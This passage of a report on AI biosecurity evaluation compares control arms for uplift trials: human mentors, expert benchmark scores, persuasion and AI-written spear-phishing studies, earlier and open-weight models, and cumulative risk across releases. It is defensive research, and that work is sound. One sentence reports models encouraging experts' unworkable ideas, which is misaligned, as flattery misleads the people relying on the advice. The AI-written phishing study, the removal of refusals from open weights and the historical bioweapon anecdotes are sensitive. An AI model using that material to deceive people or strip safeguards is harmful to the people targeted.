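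The narrow reading seems better, because the act describes the danger as "assistance" and the exclusion as "information." If any assistance could be treated as just a set of public facts, the rule about expert-level assistance would cover very little. A trial in which both arms had the relevant papers could show how much a model helps beyond supplying the information. The trial wouldn't settle the legal question, since the exclusion depends on what the model outputs, not on how much its users improve.

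California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the act's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. These definitions cover which models and developers count as "frontier," but not the exclusion for public information.

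## Human experts as the comparison

Someone who has done the work can help a beginner in ways a published paper can't, by watching them, noticing a mistake and showing them how to avoid it. But in studies that report that AI has matched or beaten "experts", the experts often did not teach anyone. Studies use experts in three roles.

| Role | What the expert does | Whose performance the study measures | Question it answers |
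|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-access control | Advises the people in the control arm | The people advised | Does AI help a novice as much as a mentor does? |
| Expert benchmark | Does the task alone | The expert | Does a model, or a novice with a model, outscore an expert? |
| Competing expert | Tries to persuade or deceive other people, as the AI does | The people on the receiving end | Does AI influence people more than a professional does? |

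Only the expert-access control is a control arm in an uplift experiment. An expert benchmark is a reference score. Comparing AI with a competing expert shows whether AI could replace a professional, not whether it makes anyone more capable.

Experts can also be the participants in both groups. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026) reports that Anthropic found PhD-level experts using its models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than experts with only the internet. Every protocol still contained errors that would have made it fail. Everyone in that comparison is an expert, and the control is internet search.

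### Tacit knowledge and weapons programs

The main reason to expect a mentor to beat a search engine is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014), people acquire it through experience, by doing the work or following someone's example.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, describe researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute who were moving very large pieces of DNA into cells. The DNA breaks unless the person handling it pipettes gently. A colleague sat beside the team's expert, used the same reagents and, as far as the colleague could tell, copied her exactly. The expert got 2,000 successful colonies and the colleague got 20. In another case, a scientist who had spent six years in a New York virology laboratory couldn't repeat his own work after returning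 to Belgium.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, argues that the same problem held back weapons programs. Her article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff couldn't produce the weapon until some of its designers came to work alongside them, and reaching production took five years. The designers filled the gaps in knowledge, but adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment, skills and conditions took three further years of experiments. The staff assigned to produce a Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

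Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some of this knowledge belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, so hiring one former member wouldn't recover all of it. Marris and colleagues credit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University with documenting how organization and the division of labor constrained weapons work in the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq. In a short statement, *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel says that tacit knowledge also mattered in the programs of non-state groups.

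Brent and McKelvey object to this reliance on tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to write down how to produce viruses. They then identify what a technical project needs to succeed and argue that language models can put those elements into words. In conversations with three models from 2024, they found the guidance on a difficult virology task accurate.

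Others expect technology to reduce the need for tacit knowledge. Marris and colleagues, who are skeptical, quote a background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention (the treaty that bans such weapons). According to that paper, web-based tools are making tacit knowledge easier to pass on.

Neither side has very good evidence. The Norwegian case shows that one person managed without formal expertise, but it was chosen because it succeeded, so we can't infer from it how many similar attempts failed. Accurate instructions also aren't evidence that a novice could carry them out. The Soviet cases have different weaknesses. Those programs had to produce weapons on a large scale, which a smaller attack might not require, and nobody knows how the plant in Kazakhstan would have done with three more years and no visitors.

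More than half of the controls in Hong and colleagues' trial learned cell culture from the web, so tacit knowledge is not an absolute barrier, at least for routine techniques in a well-equipped laboratory. It is unknown how much a mentor would have raised that proportion.

The historical argument, if right, is also hard to test with mentors. If an experienced researcher sitting beside an expert got 1% as many colonies as the expert, a few hours of advice won't pass on much skill. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* says that personal knowledge passes between people only through prolonged work side by side. A mentor who answers messages once a week would mostly provide explanations, which AI can provide too.

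### Why misuse trials have not used mentors

We have found no published misuse trial with an expert-access control, although one may exist. Hong and colleagues barred both arms from getting outside help. The nearest case is the Los Alamos pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, but its specialist helped both arms, so the difference between them doesn't show what that help contributed. The specialist might only work on another prompt with a participant in the AI arm, without explicitly pointing to the next step. The Los Alamos team warned that, because of this help, the controls' success isn't a true measure of how hard the task was.

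Education researchers compare AI tutors with human ones, as in the trial listed by Stanford SCALE, so the design is feasible in principle. Misuse trials face extra obstacles, though cost is a smaller one than it may seem. At an assumed $150 an hour, giving each of Hong and colleagues' 76 controls two hours of mentoring a week for eight weeks would have cost about $182,000, roughly a tenth of the trial's $1.9 million. But a personal mentor at every session would have cost nearly $1.8 million.

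Uneven mentors are a bigger problem. If four mentors advise 19 people each, one poor mentor affects a quarter of the arm. People who share a mentor also tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent participants. The effective size of the arm is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of participants, m the number per mentor and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of people with the same mentor. If ρ is 0.05, an arm of 76 people with four mentors is worth about 40 independent participants. With 19 mentors advising four people each, it is worth about 66.

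Ethical and legal limits depend on the task. Teaching novices ordinary techniques on harmless material is much like running a course, but teaching them the steps of a real attack would be indefensible because they would keep the skills. The Hindustan Times reports that even developing a weapon's components to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. An expert who knows the study simulates an attack might hold back even if the task is harmless.

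A trial with paid mentors also leaves out the possibility that an expert will report the attacker. If there is a probability d in each consultation that the expert becomes suspicious and goes to the police, an attacker who needs k consultations completes them all with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. In the invented example at the start of the report, 20% of people succeeded with internet search alone and 35% with search and a mentor. With 30 consultations and a 2% risk in each, the 35% falls to 35% × 0.98³⁰, or about 19%, which is slightly worse than with search alone.

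An expert-access control therefore represents an attacker with a trusted accomplice. For a lone attacker who would have to approach strangers, it sets the baseline too high and makes AI look less useful than it is. AI companies can also monitor conversations, so a fair comparison would have to include the risk of detection in the AI arm.

### What the expert scores on a virology test show

Without mentor trials, people often cite experts' scores on benchmarks, especially the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 troubleshooting questions. SecureBio asked about three dozen leading experts to take portions of the test, and they scored 22% on average, according to the Hindustan Times. The latest models at the time of that report scored 55% to 61% on their own, about the same as teams of top human virologists.

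According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts who produced the benchmark scores hadn't seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could use any resources except language models and their colleagues.

An average of 22% doesn't mean that experts are wrong about most of virology, because the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. If someone judges each of six statements correctly with probability q, and the judgments are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is q⁶. We can then work back from the scores to a rough accuracy per statement. (Real lists vary in length.)

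| Who took the test | Score | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novices with internet search | 5.1% | 61% |
| Experts | 22% | 78% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 27.7% | 81% |
| Latest models alone, May 2026 | 55–61% | 91–92% |

On this rough calculation, novices with AI were only about three points more accurate than the experts on each statement. Time may explain some of that difference, since Zhang and colleagues say their novices had ample time. Even so, novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, and marking or time limits are unlikely to explain all three results.

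This does not yet mean that AI can replace a mentor, because a written test leaves out much of what a mentor does. Each question describes what went wrong and lists possible answers, but a novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong and work out which details to mention. A mentor standing nearby may see the mistake as it happens.

A benchmark also measures what the adviser knows, not how much of it the learner picks up. Zhang and colleagues' novices often scored below the models they could consult, so some of a model's knowledge doesn't reach the learner. Human mentors may pass on more of what they know, because they can ask what the novice has tried and check whether the novice has understood, or they may pass on less if they explain badly. The expert score of 22% doesn't tell us how well novices would do if they could consult a virologist. To find out, researchers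 would have to give those novices the same test.

Novices have trouble recognizing bad advice from either a human mentor or a model, but a mentor who sees the experiment fail can withdraw the advice. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic's evaluators found that when experts proposed an unworkable idea, its models often encouraged and elaborated on it instead of suggesting an alternative, a tendency that a multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal.

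Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant gain in its main result, although models of that generation did very well against experts on written tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, therefore warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks with those from laboratory work. But the trial did not include mentors, and eight weeks with a mentor might not have produced a significant gain either.

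### Experts who compete with AI

In studies of persuasion and deception, the expert and the AI do the same job on different people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know that the emails would imitate phishing, in which a sender tries to trick people into clicking a link.

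| Email | People who clicked |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary spam, edited until email services accepted it | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues describe the AI emails as 350% better than the control group's and on par with the experts'. Both are correct, but the comparison with experts is more informative about skilled attackers, because the control emails were edited spam, which few people would consider the best a serious attacker can do.

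The experts and the AI both reached 54%, but with about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −28 to +28 points. The experts also sent one email to their whole group, offering a research collaboration, while the AI searched for information about each person and tailored each email. An expert who spent an hour on every target might have done better. But an attacker without AI often can't spend that long on each target, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

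They reported that similar studies a year earlier had found AI needed human help to match experts, and predicted that models would soon surpass the experts. Models have now done so at persuasion in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. The paper appeared in June 2026, and a follow-up survey took place in September.

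In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. They weren't told which they had been talking to. The researchers measured each effect against a neutral chat with an AI about a non-political topic, which accounted for any change caused just by having a conversation and answering twice.

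| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect compared with neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random members of the public | £12 an hour, none | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, 4 days' notice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
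| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about 16 paid hours of preparation | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Coaching didn't significantly improve their results. (The lead of 4.1 points comes from an analysis that compared each group with the AI in the same experiment. In that analysis, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

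The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, yet they did no better than the amateurs who had won through the tournament. Canvassers presumably do most of their persuading by voice, so a study that used only canvassers as its experts would have set a lower bar than one that used debaters.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

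Nobody in the experiment could paste text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The researchers needed the ban on pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaign could give its staff prepared answers to paste. So the experiment compared AI with experts who wrote every message from scratch, and a better-equipped human team might have narrowed the gap.

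In the fourth experiment, AI or one of 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio isn't, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference stays at 14.7 pence, AI would be about 11 times as effective as the canvassers at the lower limit and about 2.3 times as effective at the upper limit.

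Most of the effect on attitudes had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

These studies don't measure uplift, because none of them compared human persuaders who had AI with human persuaders who didn't. They show that someone who wants to influence strangers by text may no longer need to hire professionals, but not how much AI would add to a team that already employs them.

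### How to design an expert-access control

A workable trial would use harmless tasks and give one control arm internet search and a mentor. The following rules would suit an eight-week laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran. The numbers are proposals, not established standards.

| Choice | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Hours of contact | Two hours a week on request, plus one four-hour session side by side for each of the five tasks |
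| Mentor's qualifications | Has done the techniques by hand in the past two years and has completed the trial's own tasks in its laboratory |
| Number of mentors | About one for every four participants, assigned at random |
| Permitted questions | Anything about the task, including photographs and failed results |
| Permitted help | Unprompted advice and demonstrations on spare material, but no work on the participant's own samples |
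| AI use | Barred for mentors as well as participants |
| Logging | Every question, answer and demonstration, with its length and the wait for a reply |

The contact totals 36 hours per person, which would cost about $410,000 for 76 people at $150 an hour. The time at the bench is worth paying for because a mentor available only by text has little chance to pass on tacit knowledge. With more money, researchers could add an arm with a text-only mentor to estimate how much the demonstrations contribute.

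Recent practical experience matters more than reputation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye describe a US advisory board that reviewed a controversial flu experiment. Some members were experts in other areas but had never worked with the virus, so they failed to appreciate important experimental details.

Mentors should be free to volunteer advice, since a novice often doesn't know what to ask. The Los Alamos rule against pointing to the next step makes sense for rescuing a stuck participant, but it would handicap a mentor whose teaching is being tested. Paying mentors a bonus for each participant who succeeds would give them a reason to try hard, as the prizes did for the debaters.

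The ban on AI has to apply to mentors after hours too. McCaslin and colleagues warn that control participants may use commercial AI tools after hours, and mentors could do the same. If a mentor puts a novice's question to a chatbot and passes on the answer, the control arm is also receiving help from AI.

The logs should sort a mentor's advice by the kind of help it gives. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring information acquisition, experimental planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, and the same categories would work here. A second expert could check a sample of the answers for errors. Experts outside the trial could also read the participants' questions, without knowing where they came from, and mark the point at which they would have refused to help or called the police. That would give at least a rough estimate of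 the risk of being refused or reported, which paid mentors remove.

The trial also needs an internet-only control. Without one, equal results in the mentor and AI arms could mean that both helped a great deal or that neither helped at all. Write p₀ for the success rate with search alone, pₘ with search and a mentor, and p₁ with search and AI. The share of the mentor's benefit that AI reproduces is then

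(p₁ − p₀) / (pₘ − p₀)

If 20% of the control group succeeded, compared with 50% of the group with a mentor and 35% of the group with AI, then AI would provide half the gain that a mentor does. This share means little if the mentor barely helps, because the gain it is divided by is close to zero. A further arm with both a mentor and AI would show what AI adds for someone who already has expert help.

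To claim that AI can replace a mentor, researchers should state in advance how much worse AI could be and still count as a replacement. A difference that isn't statistically significant is not enough to support the claim. If half the people in each arm succeed and the permitted shortfall is 10 points, a trial with the usual 80% power needs about 390 people per arm, around five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A permitted shortfall of 20 points reduces that to about 100 per arm, but AI could then pass as a replacement even if it left an additional one in five novices unable to finish.

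## Earlier and open-weight models as the comparison

An earlier-model control gives the control arm an AI model that was available before the one under test. This accounts for attackers who can't find a willing expert but may still have access to an older chatbot.

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to compare it with any similar model that attackers can already get. The case for this comparison is strongest when the similar model has open weights, because nobody can withdraw them.

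Anthropic argues that researchers should compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative—in this case, the internet." A free chatbot is now about as easy to access as a search engine, so the same reasoning increasingly supports using an earlier model as the control.

### Which earlier model, and with which safeguards

Companies find it convenient to compare a new model with their own previous one, but attackers have no reason to use only one company's models, so a control arm limited to the previous model may overstate what the new one adds.

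The safeguards matter as much as the model. Suppose two models are equally capable. With either one, 40% of novices complete a task if the model never refuses, and 15% do if its safeguards are on. (The figures are invented.)

| New model | Existing model | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed, safeguards on | Closed, safeguards on | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
| Closed, safeguards on | Open weights, no refusals | 15% | 40% | −25 points |
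| Open weights, no refusals | Closed, safeguards on | 40% | 15% | +25 points |
| Open weights, no refusals | Open weights, no refusals | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

If researchers gave both arms versions without refusals, they would find no difference in any row and miss the one release that matters.

The −25-point result can't describe a real attacker, who would keep using the open model. To avoid such results, researchers can give the AI arm the open model as well as the new one. The trial then measures what the new model adds for someone who already has the open one.

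A company's safeguards sometimes make an earlier model the actual alternative to a new one. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with extra filters. When a filter catches a request in Anthropic's apps, the most recent Opus model answers instead, which was Opus 4.8 at release. Comparing Mythos 5 with an Opus 4.8 control arm would therefore measure roughly how much help the filters withhold. Anthropic describes no such arm in its trials of Mythos 5.

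### Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial by Anthropic and none by six other companies, though it evidently leaves out OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4. The six include DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, which have all released open-weight models. Anyone who wanted to use those models as a baseline would have had to run the human trial themselves.

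The trial on the list is the two-day bioweapon planning exercise described earlier. Each group had 8 to 10 members, hired through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, a technical primer, gives average scores of 25% for the internet-only controls and 63% for people using Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. The 2.53× figure comes from these scores, which differ by 38 points.

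Anthropic had set a threshold of 2.8× and judged the result close enough to matter. If the controls had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have reached 2.8×. That shift of 2.5 points is much smaller than the margin of 13 points, so it was sensible to treat a result close to the threshold as a warning.

The 1.70× figure for Claude Sonnet 4 implies a score of about 42%, assuming the same controls. Anthropic launched Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 together, but if Sonnet 4 had already been public, Opus 4 would have added about 20 points to the score attackers could already reach, rather than 38. Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

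### The virology trials for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic published with the model in November 2025, describes a different task. PhD-level biologists wrote a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Ten of them used Opus 4.5, and 11 had only the internet. Graders scored the protocols against a rubric that included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make a protocol unworkable.

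The card compares the result with earlier trials of two older models. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Critical failures (of 18) | Average score | Ratio to its own controls | Implied control score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.57 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.36 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 |

The Opus 4.5 group outscored the Opus 4 group by 0.17, but that isn't a fair estimate of what the newer model added, because participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The controls, who had no AI, also scored higher in the Opus 4.5 trial, at 0.34 compared with about 0.27, which shows how much such differences between trials matter.

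The internet-only arms allow a comparison between the two trials. Participants using Opus 4.5 outscored their controls by 0.33 and those using Opus 4 outscored theirs by 0.22, a difference of about 0.10 in favor of the newer model. This estimate assumes that the change in conditions helped people with AI as much as people without it, and groups of ten make it very rough. The ratio of AI to control scores rose by only 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97, because controls scored higher in the Opus 4.5 trial, which raised the denominator.

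Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. With these controls, a ratio of 2 required a score of about 0.68, and the Opus 4.5 group scored 0.668. The same score would have given a ratio of 2.4 against the weaker controls from the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic was right to use the controls who had the same amount of time, but a threshold that depends on how well 11 people search the web isn't very stable.

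In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of the same kind for Claude Mythos Preview, this time with an older model for comparison. Six people had only the internet, ten used Opus 4.6, and 12 used Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Mythos Preview also produced five protocols on its own. The human participants were again PhD-level biologists and had 16 hours over three days.

Anthropic gives the average scores only in a chart. Secondhand accounts put the Mythos Preview group at 0.64 but differ on the controls. One gives 0.37, and *Section 2*, an unofficial summary, gives 0.27. The Mythos Preview group's average is 1.7 times the controls' with the first figure and 2.4 times with the second.

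The critical failures are more useful for comparing models. Anthropic reports averages of 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Another unofficial page, *claude mythos preview*, gives 11.6 for the controls. If that is correct, Mythos Preview users averaged 7.3 fewer critical failures than people with the internet but only 2.3 fewer than people with Opus 4.6, so the older model provided about two thirds of the improvement.

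Anthropic calls the Mythos Preview protocols "significantly better" than the controls', but claims only that they were better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. There are other reasons not to lean on the gap of 2.3:

- Anthropic already lists a virology protocol trial in the contents of its card for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 group may come from that trial, in which case nobody assigned people at random between the two models.
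- The later card describes only the Mythos Preview versions as having no safeguards. If Opus 4.6 sometimes refused, part of the gap comes from refusals.
- People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures in the comparison Anthropic prints, fewer than people using the newer Opus 4.6. They had the same 16 hours but four days to spend them in. An extra day, or chance, apparently made as much difference as a new model.

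Nobody in any arm produced a complete protocol, which is the outcome an attacker cares about, but the fall in failures is still relevant. As a crude illustration, suppose a protocol has the same independent chance of failing at each of the 18 points. An average of 6.6 failures then gives a 0.03% chance of a flawless protocol, and an average of 4.3 gives 0.7%. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result, fewer than 1.8 failures, corresponds to about 15%. Real failures are not independent, since a biologist who misunderstands one step will often get the next one wrong too. But the calculation shows how several models in a row could improve steadily with no visible effect on complete success, until one had a large effect.

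### Trials in later system cards

The June 2026 card for Mythos 5 covers two trials. In one, seven PhD chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the controls but gives no scores. If "significant" means statistically significant, then with only three controls, a standard rank-based test would allow at most one of the 21 possible pairings of a model user with a control to favor the control. In the other trial, five teams of three planned a biological scenario with Mythos 5, and Anthropic describes no control group.

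Anthropic relied on people's judgment instead of an older-model arm. A panel from Deloitte rated Mythos 5 above Mythos Preview. In a separate exercise on protecting crops, graders estimated that the plans teams made in 16 hours with Mythos 5 would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. An expert's estimate of the counterfactual is better than none, but earlier forecasts of how novices would do in the laboratory were off by a factor of two or more.

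Anthropic reports no trial with a control group for Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no better than Mythos 5. Anthropic explains that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. This is a reasonable way to save money on any single model, but it means the evidence for a new model may consist of a comparison with an older one, which Anthropic tested against three people using a search engine.

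### OpenAI's comparison with open-weight models

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, a release it could not reverse. It expected attackers to modify the models, so before the release it modified the larger one itself, trying to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It then compared this version with closed models and with open models from other developers.

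The modified model scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had not rated High in either field. OpenAI concluded that it might add slightly to what existing open models could do in biology but didn't substantially advance the frontier. Other open models came close to it on most of the biology tests without any such modification. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

The comparison probably overstates the added risk, because OpenAI modified its own model to be as capable as possible but mostly tested its competitors' models as they were, even though attackers can modify those too. Its weakness is that the tests were automated and the models worked alone, with no control arm of people using a rival's open model.

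### How far open models lag

The open-model baseline rises as developers release new weights, and the faster open models catch up with closed ones, the sooner a comparison becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it used an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated an average lag of about three months.

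These figures use different methods, so the drop between them doesn't reliably measure how far open models have caught up. They also describe general ability. An open model could match a closed one at mathematics and coding and still be worse at virology, for instance if its developer left biological papers out of the training data.

If open-weight models lag closed ones by about three months, safeguards on a closed model keep its extra ability from attackers for about that long, unless open-weight developers also restrict their models. Critics can argue from this that safeguards achieve little. Defenders can also use the lag to estimate how long they have to prepare, and three months of warning may be useful.

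A short lag is a problem for human trials because they are slow. Hong and colleagues' laboratory work took eight weeks, not counting analysis. A team that chose the best open model as its control in January could easily publish in July, when attackers had a better one. The result would still be a valid comparison of the two models tested, but it would no longer estimate what the newer one adds to what attackers already have.

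### Small steps that add up

The main objection to using an earlier model as the control is that the baseline then includes the harm done by earlier releases. If a company compares each new model only with the one before, every release can look harmless while the total risk rises.

Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a dangerous task with search alone, and each of eight releases raises success by 15% over the model before it. The total increase is 1.15⁸ ≈ 3.06, so the success rate triples. (These figures are invented too.)

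| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous model | Gain over search alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 11.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 13.2% | 1.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 4 | 17.5% | 2.3 points | 7.5 points |
| 6 | 23.1% | 3.0 points | 13.1 points |
| 8 | 30.6% | 4.0 points | 20.6 points |

A company that ignores gains below five points would approve all eight releases.

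A trial of a single step probably wouldn't detect the gain. With the usual 80% power, it would need about 6,700 people per arm to detect the gain from the first step and about 2,000 for the last. The misuse trials so far have had between two and about 80 people in the control arm. At that size, each step would very likely show no significant difference, and a careless reader would count eight null results as strong evidence of safety. A single trial comparing the eighth model with search alone would need only about 60 people per arm.

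Drug researchers call a similar problem biocreep. Regulators can approve a new drug if trials show that it isn't worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. If the next drug is then compared with that one, using the same margin, effectiveness can decline with each generation. Suppose the original drug cures 70% of patients, a placebo cures 50%, and the margin is five percentage points. If each new drug is five points worse than the one before, the fourth works no better than a placebo.

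Researchers limit biocreep by comparing new drugs with the best-established treatment rather than the most recent one, and sometimes by including a placebo arm. They often can't use a placebo because it would deny sick people a treatment that works. AI researchers don't have this reason to leave out a control arm without AI, since giving participants only a search engine doesn't harm them.

In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the model scored 52.4% on a set of questions about creative biology, compared with 48.8% for each of two earlier models and 14% for biology PhDs. Anthropic warned that judging a model by its improvement over earlier ones can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide that a model has crossed an important threshold. For that reason, it didn't treat the test as strong evidence that Opus 4.5 was below Anthropic's next safety level.

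The Virology Capabilities Test shows the same pattern over a longer series. The cards for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview list scores of 42.9% for Opus 4.1, 47.7% for Opus 4.5, 48.3% for Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview. The score rose only 0.6 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but it rose 14.5 points over the whole series, and even Opus 4.1 scored nearly double the experts' average.

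Under company rules, how much testing a new model needs often depends on how it compares with earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so the company's policy required no new evaluations. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model didn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and it said much the same about Claude Sonnet 5 a month later.

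Such rules can permit creep if each release becomes the reference for the next, because the limit may then never apply. If the reference instead stays fixed at the last model that had a full assessment, small gains accumulate until they trigger another assessment. With a limit of 1.5×, a company in the invented example would have to run one at the third release, because 1.15³ ≈ 1.52.

Anthropic's wording has changed. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic said it must publish a new analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than those in its previous Risk Report, its periodic review of all its models. By the Mythos 5 card, it was comparing a new model with all those for which it had "publicly analyzed risks". If a few pages in a system card count as an analysis, the bar for comparison can rise between Risk Reports. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem, since each one has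 to assess the overall level of risk.

### The reply, and reporting two baselines

Defenders of the earlier-model control reply that releasing a model adds only the risk beyond what earlier models already pose. If attackers already have the seventh model in the example and will keep it, withholding the eighth prevents four points of risk, not 20.6. The developer can no longer change the other 16.6 points, so defenders argue that those points should not count against the eighth model.

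The reply is correct advice about that one decision if the seventh model has open weights, but it is weaker if the model is closed, because the owner can still add safeguards. A company that looks only at the marginal risk of a new model will never consider adding them, even though fixing the old model might reduce risk far more than delaying the new one.

The reply also treats each release as a separate choice, but a developer who expects to release eight models is choosing a policy for all eight. Someone shown the last row of the table before the first release might well have objected. If eight different companies make the releases, no company's own assessment will include the total.

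The remedy is to report both comparisons. An arm with the best available model informs the release decision, and an internet-only arm or another fixed baseline shows how much total uplift has changed. Anthropic came close to this with Mythos Preview, which makes it possible to estimate that Opus 4.6 already provided about two thirds of the improvement, although the six controls were the weak part of the design.

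Earlier models can also supply the fixed baseline. Anthropic says that it measures uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when models were much less capable. But people already had ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023, so an internet-only control gives participants less than that baseline allows. An arm using an open-weight model from 2023, such as Llama 2, would come closer. Its weights haven't changed since Meta published them, so researchers could repeat the comparison in five years with the same model. They can't do that with the web, or with a closed model once its owner retires it.

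### When a rival releases a comparable model

Some company policies explicitly take other developers' models into account. The clause mentioned earlier in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

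Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, contained a similar provision. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would then contribute little to the risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and to press the US government to regulate.

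These clauses apply the marginal-risk argument to safeguards, so they make sense if attackers would otherwise switch to the rival's model. But they could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. OpenAI tries to prevent this race to the bottom by requiring its safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's. That might work against a closed model with mediocre filters, but users can remove every refusal from an open-weight model, so almost any safeguard would meet the requirement.

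OpenAI's judgment that overall risk won't rise then matters most. An earlier-model control is the natural way to test it. The control arm would use the rival's model with its refusals removed, and the other arm would use OpenAI's own model with the weaker safeguards. As with a claim that AI can replace a mentor, OpenAI would have to set a limit in advance and show that any increase is below it. A trial of the size Anthropic has run couldn't show that, because with ten people per arm and success rates near 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 43 percentage points in either direction.

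## Keeping AI out of the control group's search tools

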